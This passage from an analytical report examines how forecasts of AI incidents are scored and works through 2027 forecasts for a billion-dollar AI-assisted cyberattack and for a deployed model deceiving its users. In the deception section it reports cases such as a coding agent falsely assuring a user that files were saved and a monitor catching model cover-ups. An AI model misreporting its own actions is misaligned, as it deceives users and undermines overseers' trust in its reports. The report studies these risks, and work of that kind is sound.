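| AI causes $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2025 | 15% | Should be No | 0.023 |
| AI theft of intellectual property worth over $10 million before 2025 | 5% | Should be No | 0.003 |
| State-backed AI attack disrupts infrastructure before July 2026 | 4% | No | 0.002 |
| AI cyberattack causes a disaster of over $1 billion before 2025 | 0.5% | No | 0.000 |

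The forecasts add up to about 1.7 expected events, and none occurred. If the forecasts were right and the seven questions independent, the chance of that would be 11%. However, the first three questions are nearly the same question, and counting them once, at 48%, raises the chance to 40%, so the result is not evidence that people overestimate the risk of incidents.

The average Brier score is 0.10. It is 0.22 for the three questions about misaligned agents and below 0.01 for the other four. The obvious explanation is that people find misalignment harder to forecast than large losses, because nobody had a past rate to start from, but the difference could also be due to the platform. All the high forecasts came from Manifold, and the three lowest came from Metaculus and RAND.

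Scores also aren't comparable between sets of questions with different base rates. In a review of its own record, Metaculus defended a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI after a critic called the results "near chance". A calibrated forecaster who always answered 29% or 71% would score about the same, so Metaculus was right that this is better than a coin toss. On questions about incidents that happen 5% of the time, however, 0.207 would be much worse than the 0.048 a forecaster would score by answering 5% every time.

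### Predictions without probabilities

Companies that sell advice or security products publish predictions of incidents every autumn, nearly always without a probability. Forrester, a market research firm, predicts in *Predictions 2026* that "an agentic AI deployment will cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals". It gives no minimum size for the breach and no rule for deciding whether an agent caused it.

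Press reports then changed the forecast's wording. Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* (2025) changed it to a "publicly disclosed data breach", which would exclude an attack that shut down a service but took no data. SecurityBrief's *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026* (2025) calls the predicted breach the first of its kind. That version would be false if an earlier case from 2025 came to light, however many breaches happened in 2026.

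Forrester's forecast should be judged by its own wording, which requires that a company deployed an AI agent, that the agent caused a breach that became public, and that people lost their jobs over it. The Hugging Face break-in fails the first condition, because OpenAI was testing the agents and Hugging Face had not deployed them. The Binance theft may also fail it, because it is unclear whether the internal AI tool the attackers used was an agent.

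The condition about dismissals will be difficult to check, since companies rarely say why someone left. Forrester's prediction should resolve Yes only if a company or a court record links a dismissal to such a breach by the end of 2026. Agents caused more trouble in 2026 than many people expected, so Forrester could reasonably claim to have been right about the trend. But readers can't score a trend, so without a documented dismissal the prediction should count as a miss.

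Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* lists four hits and two misses, but it covers only some of that year's predictions, and Forrester published it before the year was over. One hit is the prediction that three out of four companies that build ambitious agent systems on their own would fail. The evidence is a report that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI, and Forrester's own estimate that agents are "in the same ballpark". The report covers different companies and a different kind of failure, so a neutral judge would probably have declined to score the prediction.

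Forrester's *Revisiting Our 2025 Cloud Predictions* says that anyone who gets every prediction right has either recapped existing trends or said something hard to verify. A security chief quoted in TechTarget's *News brief* (2026) predicted that AI would continue to dominate the headlines and the security landscape. On January 9, TechTarget wrote that this was already proving true.

State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* reviews a falsifiable prediction that a cyberattack driven by deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. By July 2026 that hadn't happened, although the Security Council had discussed AI in a scheduled session. The prediction depended as much on diplomats as on hackers, so even a severe attack might not have led to an emergency debate.

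Readers can estimate the rough probability of such predictions from the author's record, but only if the author grades every prediction. Toews graded all ten of his for 2025 and marked five right. Radical Ventures' *10 AI predictions for 2025* claims six out of ten for 2024. When Toews writes that something "will" happen, it happens about 55% of the time by his own count. With only 20 predictions, the true rate could be from about 34% to 74%. Most of the 20 concerned business and technology, so 55% may be too high for predictions about incidents.

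Readers can't do this for Forrester, because they don't know how the other predictions turned out. The same problem arises when people look back on a whole field. If commentators make 200 predictions of particular AI incidents, each with a 5% chance of coming true, about ten will come true. If journalists then interview those ten commentators about how they knew, they will give the impression that experts can foresee incidents, although none of the commentators has any skill.

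### Questions with unclear answers

Some incident questions may never be scored because people can't agree on what happened. On Metaculus, three people's combined forecast was 19% that a large-scale cyberattack in which generative AI played an important causal role would occur by the end of 2025. The espionage campaign that used Claude is the obvious candidate. AI clearly played an important part in it, but the group got into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets. If that makes it a large-scale attack, the forecast scores 0.66. If not, it scores 0.04. The score therefore depends far more on how the judge interprets "large-scale" than on what the forecasters knew about hacking.

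Cancelling unclear questions solves the problem for individual forecasters, but it can bias the record. An incident question usually becomes unclear because something happened that nearly qualified, whereas questions about quiet years resolve to No with few disputes. If sites cancel the disputed questions, too many of the remaining ones will be clear Noes, and forecasters who always give low probabilities will look better than they should.

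Manifold's 2026 market *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires more than $100 million in damage from an AI system that acts outside its developers' intentions. Traders put the probability at 25% in May 2026. The rules exclude misuse by people, so the Binance theft wouldn't count. The Hugging Face break-in could count only if someone documented that much damage by 31 December. Investigations and repairs are expensive, but companies seldom publish their costs that quickly.

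### How many questions a fair test would need

Suppose a group of forecasters gives a 5% chance to every incident question, and the true rate is 10%. An insurer who relied on them would collect half the premium needed to cover its losses. The number of independent questions needed to expose the error is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 185

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the forecasters are right. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of catching the error if it exists.

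If the true rate is 5%, 185 questions will produce about nine events on average, with a standard deviation of three, so a count above 15 would be surprising. If the true rate is 10%, the average is 18 or 19 events, with a standard deviation of about four, and the count will be above 15 roughly 80% of the time. With far fewer questions, the two ranges overlap too much to tell the rates apart. Detecting the opposite error, a forecast of 10% when the true rate is 5%, takes about 240 questions.

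The table of incident forecasts has seven questions. If seven questions are independent, they will all resolve No 70% of the time when the true rate is 5%, and 48% of the time when it is 10%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should be only 59% confident in the 5% rate after seeing all seven resolve No.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative scored 298 questions over seven seasons, with 3,433 forecasters, before it closed. The questions covered geopolitics, technology and policy in general, but that many questions on AI incidents alone would be enough for the test. If forecasting sites resolved ten independent incident questions a year, collecting the 185 needed would take more than 18 years, and the early questions would concern models that had by then been out of use for a decade.

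In practice the questions are not independent, so the test needs more of them. A single event like the Hugging Face break-in can decide questions about autonomous attacks, loss of control and breaches at AI companies. Suppose questions come in batches of ten a year, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two outcomes in the same batch. Each batch then provides as much information as 3.6 independent questions, and the test needs about 520 questions instead of 185. The three OpenAI ratings in the AI Digest survey are not independent either, since one company decided all of them under one set of rules.

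A short record can still reveal large errors. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of ten independent events and two of them happen, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, because at least two would happen only about once in 230 times if the 1% forecasts were right. It also takes fewer questions to detect an error when events are more common. Telling a 20% rate from a 40% rate takes about 36 questions, although the error is again a factor of two.

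Question writers could learn faster by lowering the thresholds and shortening the periods, for example by asking each quarter whether an AI-assisted attack will close a hospital for a day. Good scores on those questions would show that a forecaster can judge the rate of moderate attacks, but would be weaker evidence that the forecaster can judge the rate of billion-dollar ones, because the number of attacks and the size of the largest can grow at different rates.

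## Two forecasts for 2027 worked through

Seven answered questions are too few to show whose probabilities to trust, so anyone forecasting AI incidents for 2027 should show each step and let readers change the ones they doubt. The two forecasts below use information that was public in mid-November 2026.

### Rules for a billion-dollar attack

Will a cyberattack in 2027 cause losses of at least $1 billion, with AI doing material work for the attackers? These are the resolution criteria:

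- Attack: someone breaks into, disrupts or steals through a computer system without permission. Fraud without a break-in doesn't count.
- Date: the theft, shutdown or loss of data begins between 1 January and 31 December 2027.
- Loss: the total for all victims of one campaign reaches $1 billion. It includes stolen assets at their value on the day, lost income, repairs and legal claims, but not fines or falls in share prices. The figure comes from the victim's accounts, a government or an independent published estimate. If estimates differ, the median counts.
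- AI's part: the victim, a government or the lead investigator states publicly that an AI system did work the attack depended on, such as finding the flaw, writing the exploit, moving between computers or impersonating someone to gain access. It isn't enough that the attackers used permissions belonging to an AI product.
- Deadline: the loss and AI's part must both be public by 30 June 2028. Otherwise the answer is No.
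- Disputes: three judges, named before 2027 begins, decide by majority which answer is more likely to be right.

The loss rule counts stolen assets before any recovery because the past record does. Binance and other companies froze or intercepted about 45% of what the thieves took in October. If the same happened after a $1.5 billion theft, the net loss would be only about $825 million, and a rule based on net losses would resolve the forecast as No. The rule doesn't subtract compensation either. Binance had replaced 98% of the missing tokens by 31 October, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* (2026), but it did not get them back from the thieves.

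### From three years of attacks to a range

Five attacks from 2024 to 2026 cost more than $1 billion each, and the Binance theft is the only one to which AI may have contributed materially, so the number of qualifying attacks is zero or one. Assuming a constant rate, the Jeffreys formula gives a 13% chance of a qualifying attack in 2027 if there were none in that period and 35% if there was one.

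Those figures depend on 2024 being as dangerous as 2027. Miessler's ledger of AI-assisted attacks is on course to grow 2.5-fold in 2026. If the largest attacks grow at that rate every year, 2026 counts as 0.4 of a year at 2027's level, 2025 as 0.16 and 2024 as 0.064. The three years then add up to 0.624 years of evidence, and the probabilities rise to 38% and 76%.

| Yearly growth in the rate | Years of evidence at 2027's level | Chance if the Binance theft doesn't count | Chance if it counts |
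|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 13% | 35% |
| 1.5-fold | 1.41 | 24% | 55% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.624 | 38% | 76% |

Nearly all of the range comes from two judgements: whether to count one disputed case, and whether the growth in reported attacks also applies to the largest losses. The forecasts treat 2026 as complete, although about six weeks remained, but this changes no figure in the table by more than two percentage points.

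The Binance theft probably doesn't count under these criteria, because the permissions of the company's internal AI tool may fully explain the tool's role. Binance did not conclude that AI itself made the transfers, according to dientuungdung.vn.

Some security experts told Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*, that North Korea could probably have carried out the theft without AI. The criteria don't require AI to have been necessary, so this alone wouldn't rule the case out. The article also quotes the analytics firm Chainalysis, which saw signs of automation in the laundering of the money. But automation need not involve AI, and the laundering came after the theft. Binance has invited independent experts to check its findings. Until they publish, a 25% chance that the case would count seems fair.

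### Does the growth reach the largest attacks?

Small attacks could account for most of the ledger's growth even if the number of billion-dollar attacks stays the same. But there are reasons to expect some growth in billion-dollar attacks too. Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at Immunefi, told The National that AI has made finding weaknesses easy "while fixing them still runs at human speed". Large companies have more software to fix than small ones, so a longer delay between finding weaknesses and fixing them could expose large companies too.

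AI could also remove an obstacle to very large attacks. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study self-spreading worms that lock, wipe or corrupt data. They argue that the main obstacle is the need for an "elite exploit", which works on widely used software, spreads without user action and gives the attacker extensive control.

They count two such worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion, WannaCry and NotPetya, and estimate about a 13% chance of another each year. If the two count as one event because they used the same exploit, the Jeffreys formula gives 8%.

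Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round. The median expert gave about a 12% chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. This rose to 41% if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. The median superforecaster's estimate rose from about 5% to 15%.

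The higher figures assume that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards. A 15% chance of such a model being available throughout 2027 adds 1.5 to about 4 percentage points to the chance of a $10 billion worm. That 15% is a guess. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Claude Mythos appeared, and Halstead and Righetti think those dates now look conservative.

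The survey's other answers are a reason for caution. The same respondents' estimates of the total damage from all worms in 2026 implied about ten times the historical average. Halstead and Righetti found those estimates implausible and gave them less weight.

Reasonable weights for the table are 40% on no growth, 40% on 1.5-fold growth and 20% on 2.5-fold growth. The forecast is then 22% if the Binance theft doesn't count and 51% if it does. With a 25% chance that it counts, the weighted average is 30%.

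### Why 25% is a better figure than 30%

The 76% chance in the bottom right cell of the table is hard to believe. It corresponds to an expected 2.4 qualifying attacks in 2027, but attacks above $1 billion, with or without AI, averaged only 1.7 a year from 2024 to 2026. AI could raise the total, but it would have to do so very quickly.

The overall number of major attacks provides a check. Adding the Binance theft to the ten-year list raises the Jeffreys estimate for any billion-dollar attack from 51% to about 55%, while using only the last three years gives 79%. A 65% chance, between these two estimates, corresponds to about one attack a year. If AI does material work in a quarter of such attacks, and someone who knows this says so in time, the chance of a qualifying attack is 23%. That chance falls to about 15% if the share is 15%, and rises to 34% if the share is 40%.

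A 25% forecast for 2027 is at the top of the 8% to 25% range from the last three years. This is sensible because the ledger shows AI doing more of the attack work itself. A higher forecast would be harder to justify, because many victims will never learn how the attackers worked.

The two approaches give 30% and 23%. They share much of the same data, so their rough agreement isn't strong evidence that either is right. The forecast is 25%, and anything from 15% to 40% is defensible. Someone who goes above 40% should be able to explain which new attacks AI will add, or why it will contribute materially to more than half of the attacks that would happen anyway.

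The forecast should change when the independent findings on Binance come out. If they show that an AI agent broke into the engineers' devices on the attackers' instructions, 40% would be reasonable. If they show that the attackers only used the tool's existing permissions, the forecast should fall to about 20%. The current forecast of 25% is the average of these two figures, weighted by a 25% chance of the first finding and a 75% chance of the second.

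### Rules for a deceptive model

This forecast is about whether a deployed model will deceive a user or operator in 2027. To count, a case must meet the three conditions for deceptive behaviour: the model says something false, despite having information to the contrary, in pursuit of a goal. The falsehood must concern the model's own actions. The case must occur in ordinary use, outside tests and the developer's own company, and the evidence must be public by 30 June 2028.

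The loose version also allows evidence published by anyone, including a screenshot or a link to a chat, and requires two of three judges to think deception was more likely than error.

The strict version requires two more things:

- Confirmation: the developer, a court, a regulator or an outside investigator who has read the logs confirms what the model did.
- Consequence: the deception contributes to a death, a serious injury or a loss of at least $1 million. Alternatively, the developer or a regulator withdraws the model for at least a week and gives deception as a reason.

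The March 2026 incident in which a coding agent twice assured a user that it had saved some files could satisfy the loose version but falls far short of the strict one. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is closer to the strict version in one respect, because OpenAI withdrew it within days, but the flattery was not clearly deception.

The stated reason for a withdrawal also matters. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The suspension was an export-control measure, but a rule that accepted any government restriction on a model would have counted it as evidence of deception.

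### The loose version is nearly certain

Even at the lower estimate from users' reports, about 17 cases a year, the Poisson probability of a year without a case is less than one in ten million. Reports cluster, which makes such a year more likely than that, but not by enough to change the forecast. If the question resolves No, the most likely reason is that the judges required stronger evidence than a screenshot can provide.

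A forecast of 99% is therefore reasonable, but it is of little use to an insurer or regulator, because it would be the same whether deception had halved or increased tenfold.

A more useful question would be whether three judges would accept more than 50 cases in 2027. The answer is uncertain, since the higher estimate from the same reports is about 170 cases a year. Answering the question would also produce a reviewed set of cases for the next forecast. The judges would need a fixed search method, or the count would rise with the hours they spent looking.

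### The strict version: 18%

No case from 2025 or 2026 meets the strict rules. With no events in two years, the Jeffreys formula gives 18%. If use doubles every year, those two years equal only three-quarters of a year at 2027's level of use, and the estimate rises to 35%. With so little evidence, most of that 35% comes from the half-event that the prior adds, so it makes sense to estimate the rate from its causes as well.

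We can start from the earlier example of a billion tasks and 10,000 deceptions. That rate is ten times the upper limit on cover-ups that Anthropic's monitor found in one product, to allow for false reports that the monitor would not have classed as cover-ups. If 1 in 10,000 of the deceptions causes serious harm, and someone confirms 1 in 10 of those harmful cases by the deadline, the expected number of qualifying cases is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is just under 10%.

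Nobody has measured how often a deception leads to serious harm, so a central estimate of 0.1 cases a year at 2027's level of use could well be ten times too high or too low. The forecast therefore uses three candidate rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 case a year, with starting weights of 25%, 50% and 25%.

The absence of cases in 2025 and 2026 lowers the weight on the highest rate, 1, from 25% to 14%. If use doubles every year, a rate of 1 would produce no case in those two years about 47% of the time, compared with 93% for a rate of 0.1. Averaging over the three rates gives a 15% chance of a confirmed case with serious harm in 2027. More than half of that chance comes from the highest rate, although it has the smallest weight.

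The question would also resolve Yes if a model were withdrawn over deception. The nearest published forecast is again from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median expert gave a 25% chance, or about 11% a year, that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. A withdrawal would have to involve a model already on the market and be specifically over deception, but a developer could also make it voluntarily. The 4% estimate is a guess at the combined effect of these differences.

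Together, the two routes give 18%. This happens to match the Jeffreys estimate without growth, but other reasonable weights would have given between about 10% and 30%. One reason to go lower is that many courts and regulators take more than 18 months to establish what happened.

### What the expert panel expects

No standing forecast addresses either of these questions directly, but some cover similar events. An October 2025 copy of a Manifold market shows a 25% chance that AI would cause an incident with $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2026, and a 45% chance by the end of 2027. Those probabilities imply a 27% chance of such an incident in 2027 if none occurs by the end of 2026. This is close to the 25% for a major AI-assisted attack, but the market also covers accidents.

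In the ninth survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%.

If such an event happens, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 15%, or 3% to 4% a year, depending on whether "by 2031" includes 2031. This estimate is approximate because it multiplies two medians, and the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

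A forecast of 3% to 4% for that event is compatible with a 25% forecast for a billion-dollar attack. If losses follow a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, attacks above $100 billion are 25 to 100 times as rare as those above $1 billion, so their probability is between 0.3% and 1.1%. The rest of the panel's figure would have to come from events that kill at least 50 people. Many panellists expected AI to introduce errors into critical infrastructure, and some mentioned military systems. The Metaculus forecast of an AI malfunction is much higher, at about 18% a year, but it covers events with only $1 billion of damage or 100 deaths.

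The panel also forecast the losses that victims of online crime will report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Year | Median forecast if AI progress is slow | Median forecast if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

If losses grow steadily between 2026 and 2028, they would be about $30 billion in 2027 with slow progress and $39 billion with rapid progress. Over the whole period, the forecasts imply growth of about 14% a year with slow progress and 22% with rapid progress, both below the 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031 if progress is rapid.

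Like the FBI's past totals, these forecasts are a poor guide to the chance of a major attack. As *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) points out, cybercrime causes damage through many separate incidents, while companies' safety frameworks typically focus on single events that cause large-scale harm. The two forecasts for 2031 differ by $24 billion. At the 2024 average loss of about $65,000, roughly 370,000 more victims could account for that difference without any billion-dollar attack.

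### Problems with the panel's scenarios

The FBI forecasts depend on what people understand by slow and rapid progress. titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a problem with an earlier LEAP question about these scenarios. According to the survey report, the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the experts had estimated what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid.

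The probability that progress is rapid can differ a lot from the probability that the panel will declare it rapid, even if everyone reasons perfectly. For example, a forecaster might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens and to declare it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. They should then give a 36% chance that the panel will declare progress rapid. The actual question differed from both because it asked for a share of panellists rather than a probability. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

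The institute corrected its report but defended the question, arguing that researchers can score a forecast of what the panel will say, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. That is a good reason to ask the question, but researchers also need to ask people directly how likely they think rapid progress is.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also argues that the "slow" scenario is too optimistic about the technology. In it, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Bouchard thinks the chance of AI reaching the scenario's capabilities by then is below 0.1%. If Bouchard is right, the slow-progress forecasts in the table can't serve as a lower limit, because actual progress could be slower than in the scenario.

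For software, the experts have instead underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed in May, METR had published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos. Bouchard's objection is weaker for cyberattacks, because they depend far more on software than on household robots.

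None of this affects the 62%, since that question didn't depend on a scenario. Nor does it show that the panel underestimates incidents.

### Why a Delphi study gives higher figures

Saeri, Graham and colleagues report much higher probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led the study. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds.

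The experts rated 24 AI risks over the five years to September 2030. They gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments took no additional measures against them. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy. They put the chance at 21%, or 4.6% a year, for the single category that combined weapons and cyberattacks. With practical and affordable measures, their estimate fell to 12%, or 2.5% a year.

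So one category in the Delphi study has about the same yearly probability as all AI-driven events in the LEAP survey, although LEAP's threshold was only 50 deaths. The combined probability of all the risks in the Delphi study must be higher. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated, but the chance of at least one is at least 21.5%, the probability of the highest-rated risk.

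The biggest reason for the gap is probably what counts as harm. LEAP asked about an event, while the Delphi experts could add up harm over five years. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports one expert's objection that if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work, the damage would already exceed $1 million. By the same arithmetic, if two million such workers lost a year's work, the result would be a $100 billion catastrophe without any single event. Cybercrime losses can build up too. At the 2025 rate, losses reported to the FBI would pass $100 billion in five years, although complaints that mention AI account for only a small part.

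Another difference is that LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, which a minority of high estimates can raise a lot. If seven experts out of ten say 5% and three say 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 21.5%. The Delphi experts did disagree sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

The format may have raised the figures further. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no firm view might put a few points on every level, and an even split would give catastrophe 20%. The financial scale also had a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose a level that didn't fit.

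The choice of experts probably mattered too. They rated only risks in their own fields, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. But expertise alone doesn't explain the gap, since LEAP's superforecasters gave a higher probability than its experts.

A reader of *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum post about the study, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes instead of just AI. The study covered only AI, so its results can't settle this. LEAP collected both forecasts for a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance of such a disaster from AI by 2100 and 15% from any cause.

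MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That conclusion needs calibrated probabilities, but Saeri and colleagues describe theirs as a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They also say their figures are within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms. An insurer could not set a premium from agreement that loose, because estimates of 2% and 20% would count as agreeing.

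Researchers could find out which explanation matters most by giving one group of experts both sets of questions and reporting the mean and the median. If the gap disappeared when the Delphi question required a single event, it would be due to the wording and not to how dangerous the experts think AI is.
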